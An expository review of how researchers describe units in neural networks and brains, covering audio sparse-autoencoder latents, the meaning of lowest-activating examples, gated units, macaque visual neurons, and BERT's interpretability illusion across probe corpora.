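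To compare the rules, Faisal and colleagues had a captioning model describe the top four clips of each latent and a language model name what the captions shared. They then checked how well the names matched the sound labels of a separate collection. The F1 was 0.42 for ranking by the mean, 0.45 for coverage and 0.60 for the combined score, compared with 0.15 for randomly chosen clips. The network and captioning model were the same throughout, so pooling alone made a large difference. The F1 measures how well names match labeled sounds in the collection, so it does not directly test whether each latent responds to what its name describes. Experts rated 50 of the names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, but they judged the names against the same top clips.

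The combined score is itself biased toward long sounds. When activations are never negative, the mean equals the average strength while the latent is active, multiplied by the coverage. The score is therefore strength × coverage², and a latent that is active for half of a clip needs four times the strength to match one that is active throughout. This suits rain and engines better than door knocks, and a latent for door knocks might be described by a long sound it responds to only weakly.

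Pooling can also change what researchers conclude about a whole layer. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition network, and looked for latents that respond to speech more often than to music or other sounds. They measured how often a latent responds both by the share of clips in which it was active at least once and by the share of individual frames in which it was active. Between layers 6 and 7, the proportion of speech latents fell sharply to a few percent by the clip measure, but rose from about 2% to 3.5% by the frame measure. A latent counts as active in a clip even if it is active in only one frame, so the clip measure doesn't distinguish a brief response from a constant one.

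Ranking moments instead of whole clips avoids pooling a unit's activations across each clip, just as ranking positions within images avoids pooling across each image. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) describes units by their strongest responses to 10,000 two-second clips, with the sound turned up around the moment of highest activation. This makes phonemes (individual speech sounds) clearly audible. If the volume were even, a listener might only notice that someone was talking.

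### Captioning the top clips

*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu et al., 2024) introduced the first automatic method for describing units in audio networks in natural language. For each unit, the method takes the five clips with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. A captioning model describes each clip, and a language model summarizes what the captions in each group have in common. A calibration step then compares the top and bottom summaries and removes statements whose similarity exceeds a threshold of 0.7. FALCON similarly removes words that also fit its contrast images.

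People rated the descriptions, and Wu and colleagues tested them by ablation, which meant switching off units whose descriptions mention a concept to remove that concept from the network. They also compared the top clips of 22,612 units whose descriptions include "loud" with those of 32,734 units whose descriptions don't, to confirm that the first group's clips are louder. They did the same with pitch for units described as "high-pitched". These checks are valuable because software can measure loudness and pitch without relying on a captioning model. But they only test whether the word fits the top clips. A unit's top clips could be loud because it responds to chainsaws rather than to loudness in general.

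Captioning errors are a known weakness of this procedure. One summary in *AND* mentions a frog, although none of the unit's top clips is labeled "frog". Unless a frog is audible behind one of the labeled sounds, the captioning model or the language model added it in error. Aparin and colleagues found a latent that responds to the syllable "ba", but their automatic procedure described it as "a man is speaking". They attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and other non-speech sounds. The description is true of the clips, but it would fit thousands of other units in a speech network. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) judged that audio models could not yet describe latents as reliably as language models do for text.

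In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) study a network that reads text and generates speech, so some of its latents respond mainly to text and others mainly to sound. For each latent that responds mainly to sound, they cut one-second clips centered on the moment of highest activation and gave the five strongest to Gemini 3.0 Pro, which wrote a label. Gemini then rated how well the label fitted lower-ranked examples of the same latent and examples from other latents.

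They report the results as AUROC, the probability that an example of the right latent gets a higher rating than one of another latent. Guessing gives 0.5. Text labels scored 0.921 and audio labels 0.653. The audio score could be low because the labels were wrong, because Gemini failed to recognize what correct labels described in one-second clips, or because the latents respond to less uniform things. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that the same model wrote the labels and rated the examples, so it could also repeat a mistake and raise the score.

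Some of the labels nevertheless passed a much stronger test. When the researchers increased the activation of a latent labeled as laughter while the network generated speech, the probability of laughter in the output rose from 0.015 to 0.791, according to a separate classifier.

### Counting responses for each class of sound

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) use clips with existing class labels, such as "dog" or "siren", instead of captions. They count how often a unit is active for each class, using every clip and not only those that excite the unit most.

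They studied a general-purpose audio network that had learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of spectrograms. It has 12 layers of 3,072 units. For each unit and each class c, P(c) is the share of the class's clips for which the unit's activation is above zero. Dividing by the total over all classes gives shares that add up to 1:

q(c) = P(c) / (sum of P over all classes)

The measure, Audio Activation Probability Entropy or AAPE, is the entropy of these shares:

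AAPE = − sum over all classes of q(c) · log q(c)

A low AAPE means that a few classes account for most of the unit's activity. Suppose a unit is active for 90% of dog clips, 5% of rain clips and 5% of siren clips. Its shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and its AAPE is 0.39 with natural logarithms. A unit active for half of the clips in each class has equal shares and an AAPE of 1.10, the highest possible value for three classes.

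Because of the division, AAPE does not reflect how active a unit is overall. A unit that is active for 9% of dog clips and 0.5% of each of the others also has an AAPE of 0.39, although it is inactive for most dog clips. Kawamura and colleagues therefore use two filters besides AAPE. They discard the least active 5% of units, keep the 1% or 2% of the rest with the lowest AAPE, depending on the dataset, and from those select the units with the highest P(c) for a class.

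Across eight datasets of everyday sounds, speech and music, classes had an average of about 102 such units, and nearly every class had at least one. A network with the same architecture that had learned from labeled sounds had about 55 per class, and at least one for 87% of the classes. The comparison suggests that learning without labels produced more units that are useful for new categories. The absolute numbers are less informative, because a filter that keeps the lowest 1% always keeps something, however weakly the units specialize. AAPE also ignores the strength of a response, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. A top-five list has the opposite weakness, because it shows only the inputs that produce the strongest responses.

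Kawamura and colleagues then disabled some of the selected units by setting their outputs to zero. In a test of emotion recognition, disabling 22 units shared by anger and happiness reduced accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Disabling 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects. This is good evidence that the network's representation of these emotions depends partly on the shared units, especially since 22 units are less than 0.1% of the total.

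The result for music is harder to interpret. Classical and jazz shared 26 units, and the classifier had recognized both genres perfectly. Disabling these units improved the accuracy for country and pop, while disabling 26 random units changed nothing. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the network had misclassified some songs because it relied too much on these units. The units affect the output, but a drop in accuracy for classical and jazz would have been stronger evidence that they are classical and jazz units than the improvement in other genres.

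### Building descriptions from acoustic tags

Concept induction searches for a logical expression that fits the inputs that activate a unit strongly and excludes those that activate it weakly. The method began in vision, and Das and Hitzler (2026) adapted it to music in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*. Music clips don't come with a list of their contents, as images do with visible objects, so they had to create the vocabulary first.

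They cut recordings into three-second pieces and calculated 57 acoustic measurements for each, such as tempo and average energy. They converted some of these into tags. A piece in the top quarter for energy gets the tag "Loud", one in the bottom quarter gets "Soft", and one in between gets neither. "Bright" and "Dark" similarly describe whether the energy is mostly at high or low frequencies, and "Rich" and "Pure" describe how widely the energy is spread across frequencies.

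Das and Hitzler trained two small networks, one to recognize five genres and one to recognize five instruments, and examined the 32 units in the last hidden layer of each. A unit's positive set contains the pieces that activate it to at least 60% of its maximum, and its negative set contains those that activate it to 20% or less. The reasoning program then searches the tags for a combination such as "Bright and not Rich".

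To test a description, they took new pieces that fit it and counted how many activated the unit strongly. They regarded the description as confirmed if at least half did. For confirmed descriptions, they also tested whether pieces that fit activated the unit significantly more than pieces that didn't:

| Task | Units that activated | Confirmed | Also statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 32 | 9 | 7 |
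| Instrument | 28 | 10 | 9 |

Most of the descriptions failed even by a lenient standard. The image study by Dalal and colleagues had required 80% of the new images to pass, not half. Das and Hitzler also based each percentage on only ten pieces, so if five activate a unit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for testing nine or ten units at once, would leave four significant results for genre and three for instruments.

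The threshold for a strong response also changes between the two stages, because Das and Hitzler recalculate the maximum from the new pieces. If a unit peaked at 10 on the original pieces but reaches only 2 on the new ones, its threshold falls from 6 to 1.2. Responses that would originally have put a piece in the negative set could then confirm a description.

The tags are based on the same 57 measurements that the network receives as input. There is therefore no captioning model to make mistakes, and the vocabulary is certain to contain information that the network can use. But the network never receives the sound itself, and most of the measurements are already averages and variances over three seconds. Neither the units nor a description like "Crisp and Soft" can distinguish a sound that fades in from one that fades out. The method would need a richer vocabulary to describe units in a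 network that processes how a sound changes over time.

### Loudness, overlapping sounds and clip length

In *AND*, "loud" appears in the descriptions of 41% of the units in the loudness check. In the full results of Das and Hitzler, some form of "Loud" or "Soft" appears in 36 of 60 descriptions. Words that fit so many units do little to distinguish one unit from another, even when they are accurate.

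Volume can also raise a clip's rank for a unit that detects something else. Spectrograms often use a logarithmic scale, on which making a recording k times stronger adds log k to every frequency band. This changes a first-layer unit's pre-activation by log k times the sum of its weights. If the unit has weights of 1 and −1 for two bands, the sum is zero and volume has no effect. With weights of 1 and 0.5, every increase in volume raises the activation, and the loudest recordings of a sound move to the top of the list. This calculation covers only the first layer, and later layers can strengthen or cancel the effect. The loudness check in *AND* compares different recordings, so it can't show how many of the "loud" units respond to volume itself. Playing the same clips at several volumes would show this.

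Overlapping sounds are harder to separate than objects in a photograph. A researcher can crop a dog out of a street scene, but when a dog barks in traffic, the two sounds add together in the same waveform. Cropping the clip to the moment of highest activation removes the sounds before and after it but leaves the traffic under the bark. Kawamura and colleagues chose datasets with a single sound source per clip to avoid this problem. Still, the units for "train" in one dataset overlapped more with the units for "wind" in another than with that second dataset's units for "train", probably because train recordings often contain wind. This is indirect evidence that background sounds influence which units get a label. Because the datasets used single-source clips, the results also don't show whether the same units would respond to a siren in a busy street.

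The effect of clip length on unit descriptions has been little tested, but some of it can be calculated. Koriagin and colleagues use one-second clips, Das and Hitzler three-second clips and Dieleman 30-second clips, but none of them compares descriptions across lengths. If a unit has an activation of 10 for one second and 0 otherwise, its mean is 2 over a five-second clip and 0.33 over a 30-second clip. Counting whether a unit is active at all favors longer clips instead. A unit that is active at random in 2% of seconds will be active at least once in about 10% of five-second clips and 45% of 30-second clips. In a probe set of mixed lengths, the mean therefore favors short clips for brief sounds, while the maximum gives long clips more chances to rank high.

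Very short excerpts may leave out what makes a sound recognizable. Aparin and colleagues collect the frames in which a latent is active, join them together and cut the result into two-second pieces for captioning. This gives the captioning model more audio, but it can place moments side by side that were seconds apart in the recording, creating rhythms or transitions that the network never received. Padding can also distort the ranking of excerpts. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so a two-second clip may be padded with 28 seconds of silence, which would dominate any average over the full input. Koriagin and colleagues exclude padded positions before they search for the highest activations.

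## What the lowest-activating examples show

Sorting a probe set by activation always produces lowest-activating examples, even if they have nothing to do with the unit. *AND* summarizes the five lowest clips for every audio unit, and concept induction uses low-activation images as counterexamples. What a researcher can learn from such inputs depends on the unit's response function, the rule that turns its input into an activation.

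### Four response functions

Suppose four inputs give a unit pre-activations of 2, 0, −0.75 and −3. Four response functions would turn them into these activations:

| Pre-activation | Linear | ReLU | Squared | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 9 | −0.004 |

Suppose four inputs give a hidden unit pre-activations of −3, −0.75, 0 and some positive value. The input at −3 has the lowest activation if the unit is linear, the input at 0 does if the unit squares its pre-activation, and the input at −0.75 does if it uses GELU. With ReLU, all but the positive input tie at zero.

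A linear unit passes on its pre-activation unchanged, as does a direction in a layer's activation space. Leaving out the bias, the activation is

a(x) = w · x = |w| × |x| × cos θ

where w is the list of weights, θ is the angle between the input and the weights, and |w| and |x| are their norms. A norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For an image with its average brightness subtracted, it measures contrast. If all the inputs have the same norm, only the angle matters. The activation is highest when the input matches the weights and lowest when it is their exact negative, with light and dark reversed. Unrelated inputs, at angles of about 90°, end up in the middle of the list.

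If the norms differ, inputs with large norms are overrepresented among both the highest- and lowest-activating examples. An image with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 5 × |w|, which is higher than the 3.6 × |w| of a much better match with a norm of 4 and a cosine of 0.9. In deeper layers, the exact negative of an input pattern may not exist, because if the previous layer uses ReLU, its activations are never below zero and no input can reverse them all. The lowest-activating examples are then inputs that excite the earlier units to which this unit assigns negative weights.

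The lowest-activating examples for a ReLU unit are usually arbitrary. If the unit responds to 10% of 50,000 images, the other 45,000 tie at zero, and the nine "lowest" are whichever ones the sorting program places at the bottom. These nine may still look alike. If the images are in order of class and the program keeps tied items in their original order, all nine could show the same species of fish. A language model could easily name what they share, and it might well give the same description to hundreds of other units.

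An energy unit adds up squares. Neuroscientists use it as a model of complex cells, which respond to stripes of a particular orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The simplest version has two sets of weights:

a(x) = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

Both sets of weights are striped patterns with the same orientation, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Stripes of the right orientation and width have dot products A cos p and A sin p with the two patterns, where p depends on the position of the stripes. The squares add up to A², whatever p is. Reversing light and dark doesn't change the activation either, so the opposite of a top example is another top example. The activation is zero for any input orthogonal to both patterns. An image of 10,000 pixels can therefore vary in 9,998 independent directions without exciting the unit. The lowest-activating examples may include a blank wall, stripes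 at the wrong angle and a patch of fur, which have nothing in common except that they match neither pattern.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The GPT-2 and Pythia language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) use it. It multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below z:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

When z is large and positive, Φ(z) is close to 1 and the pre-activation passes through almost unchanged. When z is very negative, Φ(z) is so small that the product z × Φ(z) is close to zero. In between, the curve dips below zero. Its slope is Φ(z) + z × φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The slope is zero near z = −0.75, where Φ(z) is about 0.227, so the minimum is about −0.17.

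The bottom-activating examples of a GELU unit are therefore inputs with only mildly negative pre-activations. Inputs with strongly negative pre-activations have activations just below zero, so they rank higher, next to inputs irrelevant to the unit. The same activation can also come from either side of the function's minimum, since pre-activations of −0.3 and −1.4 both give about −0.11. A researcher looking for the inputs that most suppress a GELU unit should sort by pre-activation instead.

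### Gated units

Current language models mostly use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the default in large language models is a version called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of a single SwiGLU unit as

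activation = Swish(gate) × in

"Gate" and "in" are the two weighted sums, each with its own weights. Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid and has much the same shape as GELU, with a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.28. Either sum can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations:

| Gate | In | Swish(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
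| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A negative activation can come from a positive gate and a negative "in", or from a negative gate and a positive "in". A positive activation can come from both being positive or both being negative. The unit multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the network's running representation of the text, so a strongly negative activation affects the network as much as a strongly positive one, but in the opposite direction.

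Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose "in" weights detect whether the network's current prediction favors the word "review". When a verb should come next, the unit's activation is strongly positive if "review" is likely and strongly negative if the prediction disfavors it. The bottom examples of such a unit are as informative as the top ones. Which end counts as the top is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the "in" weights and the output weights swaps the two lists without changing the unit's effect on the network.

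Gated units are also related to energy units, since *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) shows that they compute piecewise quadratic functions. When the gate is large and positive, Swish hardly changes it, and the activation is close to a plain product of two sums, u and v. Any such product is the difference of two squares:

u × v = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4

A gated unit subtracts the second square, so its activation can be negative and its lowest-activating examples can share a specific pattern. An energy unit only adds squares, so it has no negative activations in which to find such a pattern.

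Reading both the highest- and lowest-activating examples can still miss what a gated unit does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) collects the 16 strongest examples for each combination of signs of the gate and the "in", from 45,734 texts. One unit in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, has output weights that promote the word "again". Its largest positive activations occur on words with no obvious connection to "again", such as "door". Its largest negative ones tend to come just before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". The connection appears only when the gate and the "in" are both negative, often on the word "once", where "again" is a likely continuation. These activations are positive but small, so neither a top list nor a bottom list would include them.

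### Brain cells with two kinds of extreme image

Researchers can look up an artificial unit's response function, but for a brain cell they have to infer from its responses whether the lowest ones are meaningful. In the traditional picture, a visual neuron barely fires until something like its preferred stimulus appears, much like a ReLU unit with a high threshold. Its least activating images would then be an arbitrary selection.

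The most extensive evidence against this account as a general rule comes from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded from two areas of the macaque visual cortex: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and V4, where neurons respond to more complex shapes, textures and colors. A monkey can view only several thousand different images in a session, so the researchers built digital twins, networks trained to predict each neuron's firing from the image, and tested those on far more images.

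The researchers kept the 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 whose predicted responses to new images had a correlation of more than 0.4 with the recorded ones. They then gave 1.2 million ImageNet photographs the same norm within the part of the image that the neurons respond to, and ran them through the twins. Without equal norms, high-contrast photographs could have made up most of both the highest- and lowest-activating examples, as they do for a linear unit.

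To separate the neurons that fit the traditional picture from the others, they measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses:

skewness = average of ((a − mean) / standard deviation)³

Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and large when a few responses are rare and strong. A unit that is either on or off has a skewness of 0 if it is on for half of the images, 2.7 if it is on for 10%, and 9.8 if it is on for 1%. The researchers called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse. These neurons tended to have a higher baseline, which is the rate at which a neuron fires while the monkey looks at a plain gray screen. A higher baseline leaves room for images to lower the firing rate as well as raise it.

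For most of the non-sparse neurons, the least activating images were about as coherent as the most activating ones. The researchers used a model of how people judge image similarity to compare each neuron's ten least activating images with one another and with random images. The ten were significantly more alike than chance for all 168 non-sparse neurons tested in V4 and for 281 of 315 in V1. The researchers call this dual-feature selectivity, meaning that one visual feature excites the neuron and a different one suppresses it. On the project's web page, Franke and Karantzas describe the two extremes of activation as "often qualitatively different rather than simple inverses", so a linear unit would be a poor model of these neurons.

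The researchers also simulated two textbook V1 cells to see which images would activate them least. The simple cell was a linear unit whose weights formed a striped pattern. Its least activating images had stripes of the same orientation as its most activating ones, but with the light and dark bands shifted. The complex cell was an energy unit, and its least activating images had no common pattern. The recorded V1 neurons matched neither simulated cell. Their least activating images were coherent, and differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width and texture as well as in the position of the bands.

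These controls rule out the two simplest explanations, but other familiar response functions could still produce the result. For example, if an energy unit subtracts a second energy, its lowest-activating examples would be coherent but have a different orientation from its highest-activating ones. The study did not identify the circuits responsible for the suppression.

The twins' predictions could be compared with recorded firing on only 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4. For non-sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to bring recorded firing below the baseline. For sparse neurons, the recorded response to that image could be almost anywhere in the neuron's range. This would be expected if most images leave a sparse neuron near its minimum, because their order would then be mostly noise, like the order of tied images for a ReLU unit.

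The least activating images also helped explain responses to ordinary images. In V4, an image's similarity to the most and least activating images explained an average of 23% of the variance in non-sparse neurons' predicted responses. Replacing the least activating images with random ones significantly reduced the explained variance for non-sparse neurons but made little difference for sparse ones.

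The researchers found the same kind of selectivity in three areas of the mouse visual cortex. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to a few monkeys, although the features differ between the species.

### What the reviewers questioned

In the reviews eLife published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer was concerned that the twins captured only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well. The researchers replied that V4 neurons have more complex preferences and that the models lacked some context, such as the parts of the image outside the crop and the images shown just before. They had also restricted the analysis to neurons that the twins predicted well, so the poor fits don't undermine the findings about those neurons. But the share of V4 neurons with a meaningful low end remains uncertain, because the excluded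 half may behave differently.

The same reviewer pointed out that giving images equal norms removes the effect of contrast completely only if a neuron is linear. Two photographs can have the same norm even if one concentrates its contrast in a few sharp edges and the other spreads it over a fine texture. A non-linear neuron may respond differently to them for that reason alone. The researchers agreed and weakened their claim, adding that contrast could still have some effect, particularly on the suppressive side.

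The other reviewer asked whether 2 was a good cut-off for skewness, since the paper's examples were all clear-cut. The researchers replied that they had chosen it for convenience, that skewness varies continuously, and that their main findings don't depend on the exact value. The cut-off is therefore not a natural boundary that can be carried over to artificial units.

The first reviewer also questioned how new the finding was, noting that earlier studies had already shown suppression by particular natural images. The reviewer doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was much of an advance. The researchers added a citation to this work, but argued that they had found a broader principle in which neurons in an area draw on a shared set of features, and a feature that excites one neuron often suppresses another.

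The most important objection for anyone relying on digital twins is that nobody had checked their responses to the full set of 1.2 million images against real neurons. The researchers replied that, in tests, the selected images also ranked at the extremes in separately trained models. For V4, the second model had a different architecture. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but the models were trained on the same kind of recordings and could share errors. The revision changed only the text and added no analyses.

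### Suppression in living animals

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 neurons in two macaques, trained a model of each neuron, and searched 500,000 photographs for those the model predicted would excite or suppress the neuron most. In the next recording session, they showed the monkeys these photographs among hundreds of random ones.

The typical neuron responded more weakly to its predicted least activating images than to about 94% of the random images, and more strongly to its predicted most activating images than to about 98% of them. Neurons fired less during the least activating images than during the blank gray screen that followed. This is the best evidence that the images suppress the neurons, because an image that merely lacked the preferred feature should leave a neuron near its baseline. Real photographs suppressed the neurons more strongly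 than images synthesized to suppress them.

Two V4 neurons with similar most activating images also usually had different least activating images, so a researcher could not have worked out one set from the other. For linear units, the most activating pattern would determine the least activating pattern.

Gondur and colleagues made the same measurements in ResNet-50, an image classifier that uses ReLU. The V4 neurons had a median skewness of 0.87. The network's units had a median of 0.99 in an early layer, 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one. The lowest-activating examples are therefore least promising for units in late layers, which are often the ones researchers most want to describe because they tend to respond to whole objects.

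They also tested whether the lowest-activating images help people predict responses. Volunteers saw pairs of images and chose the one that would produce the larger response in a given neuron or unit, with feedback after each of 100 choices. Before starting, the volunteers studied 36 reference images from the top, the bottom or both ends of the unit's response range, or saw no reference images. For the models of V4 neurons, people did best with images from both ends, while images from one end alone helped little or not at all. For ResNet-50 units, the top images were enough, and adding bottom images made no clear difference.

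Bottom images can still be useful for training a machine. When Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate ResNet-50 units, networks trained on both top and bottom images did much better than those trained on top images alone, even though the units used ReLU. Their explanation is that a network trained only on the top images of a dog detector learns to distinguish breeds and sizes, but doesn't learn that the unit is inactive for cats and airplanes. As in concept induction, the bottom images serve as examples of what doesn't excite the unit. They don't need to have anything in common to do this, so a description of what they share could be meaningless.

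### Generating new images from both descriptions

If the images at the low end share a real suppressive feature, a written description of them should be enough to produce new images that also suppress the neuron. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested this with digital twins of macaque neurons. Their procedure for each neuron was:

1. Find the 15 most activating and 15 least activating images among 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.
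2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also takes images, write a detailed caption for each one. From the captions alone, it then describes what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
3. Turn each description into 15 different prompts, and have the image generator Imagen 4.0 make a picture from each.
4. Rotate, shift and slightly resize each picture, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
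5. Compare this response with the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The fourth step is necessary because language models are poor at specifying exact positions and angles. A V1 neuron may respond only to edges within a narrow range of orientations, and "a diagonal edge" isn't precise enough to specify that range. The search alone could produce extreme responses, so the researchers applied it to random photographs as a baseline.

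They used the low end only for non-sparse neurons, so the numbers of neurons differ:

| Area and direction | Neurons | Threshold | From descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

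Each percentage is the share of neurons whose best picture passed the threshold. Descriptions of the low end worked as well as descriptions of the high end in V4, but failed for more than 40% of the neurons in V1.

The comparison with random images may be too favorable. By definition, a random photograph has a 5% chance of being in the lowest 5%. Among 15 independent random photographs, at least one would fall in that range about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The baselines are far below this, so Lad and colleagues probably did not count the best of 15 random images in the same way. The generated pictures resemble one another, so they amount to fewer than 15 independent tries, but much of the 56.6% for V1 suppression could still be due to chance.

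The evidence is clearer with a stricter threshold of the lowest 1%. The least activating of 15 random photographs would meet it for about 14% of neurons, whereas the generated pictures met it for 47.8% in V1 and 78.9% in V4. The V1 descriptions therefore seem to capture some real suppression, and the V4 results are hard to explain by luck under either threshold.

Lad and colleagues suggest that V1 suppression may be too varied for a single description, or that language may be too coarse for features like exact orientation and stripe width. The second explanation is less convincing on its own, because descriptions of what excites V1 neurons need the same vocabulary, and they succeeded for 96.1% of the neurons. Some V1 neurons may also resemble energy units. If so, many unrelated images would produce similarly low responses, and no description could pick out the lowest. The higher baseline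 for random images in V1 is consistent with this possibility.

The test used only the digital twins, and no monkey saw the generated pictures. The results show that the descriptions predict the twins' responses, but this is evidence about the neurons only to the extent that the twins respond to generated pictures as the neurons would. Lad and colleagues call experiments on animals an essential next step. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the network underlying the V4 twins all learned from pictures much like those in ImageNet, which also supplied the extreme images. The models could therefore rely on the same features even if those features matter less to the real neurons. The random photographs also came from ImageNet and did much worse, so this overlap can't explain the whole result, but it could make the descriptions look more widely valid than they are.

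### Whether the unit has a baseline

A bottom list is worth reading when the unit has a baseline from which inputs can suppress it. Lad and colleagues applied this rule to neurons, and it carries over to artificial units. Even a ReLU unit can meet the condition if its bias is large enough. The unit in an earlier example added 1 for a dog and subtracted 2 for water, with no bias, and three of its four images tied at zero. A bias of 3 separates them:

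| Image | Activation with no bias | Activation with a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 4 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 3 |
| Dog in a lake | 0 | 2 |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1 |

The blank wall now shows the baseline, and both pictures with water produce activations below it. A researcher reading the bottom of this list would correctly conclude that water suppresses the unit.

An artificial unit's response to a plain gray image or a silent clip gives a rough baseline. The median activation over the probe set is a useful second estimate, because a blank input may be unusual for the network rather than neutral. If hardly any inputs fall below either value, the list of lowest-activating examples is probably arbitrary. This is normal for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are zero for most inputs. In some designs, they are zero because other latents had larger values.

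Sorting by pre-activation breaks the ties, but the new order may not be very meaningful. The rest of the network never receives a ReLU unit's negative pre-activations, so training probably does little to make the differences between them meaningful. Gondur and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a classifier to recognize objects from the responses of V4 models or from the pre-activations of ResNet-50 units. When they removed the low ends of the responses, the classifier needed 2.5 times as many V4 models to reach the same accuracy, but only 1.6 times as many ResNet-50 units. The low pre-activations contained information about the objects, but less than the low responses of the V4 models.

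## How the choice of data changes the top examples

A unit's top-activating examples can only show concepts that the probe set contains. More surprisingly, the same unit can have a clear but different pattern in each of several probe sets.

### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT puts a marker in front of each sentence. The final layer's output at that marker is a list of 768 numbers, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

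The ranking covered 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora (164,246 sentences), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and sentences from online novels (198,085). In the Quora corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what a song means, such as one by Johnny Cash. A researcher with only this corpus would probably have called the neuron a detector of song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. None of these three descriptions fits the top sentences from the other two corpora.

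To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten along a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random from a corpus. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it was a top list or a random draw. A pattern could be a shared topic, phrase or form, and at least three of the ten sentences had to fit it.

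| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top list of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top list of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the researchers found an average of about 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

The samples are small, but the gap between top lists and random draws is too large to be due to chance. The comparison between neurons and random directions is much less precise, since the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. The 25 neuron lists also include only five to eight from each of the four corpora, so it isn't clear how many neurons the average of 2.5 patterns is based on.

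People also see patterns in unrelated sentences. Going by the last row of the table, an annotator working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random draws. The annotators also differed a lot. One recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, and another recorded 23 for 40. A set counted as having a pattern if both annotators saw one, even if they saw different patterns.

### Why every corpus has its own pattern

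If BERT summarized each sentence with two numbers instead of 768, every sentence would be a point on a map. Similar sentences would be close together, and each corpus would have its own region, with the Quora questions in the northwest and the novels in the southeast. A neuron or a random direction would be a compass direction, and a sentence's activation would be how far it lies in that direction.

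If the direction is northeast, a sentence's activation is its distance east plus its distance north. The furthest Quora question might be at (2, 5) and the furthest sentence from the novels at (5, 2). Both have an activation of 7, although they are far apart on the map and have nothing in common. The other top Quora questions are also near (2, 5), on the northeastern edge of the Quora region, so they are probably about similar things, such as songs. The top sentences from the novels are also close together, on the edge of their region. Any direction leads to an edge of each region, so a random direction can produce lists as coherent as a neuron's.

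Bolukbasi and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 numbers, so the corpora occupy different regions. The evidence that top sentences are close neighbors is weaker. Two sentences can have the same high activation for one neuron and differ in the other 767 numbers, so they aren't necessarily close together. The researchers compared how close the top sentences were to one another with how close they were to their nearest neighbors, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but both values are too close to zero to establish that closeness explains most of the patterns.

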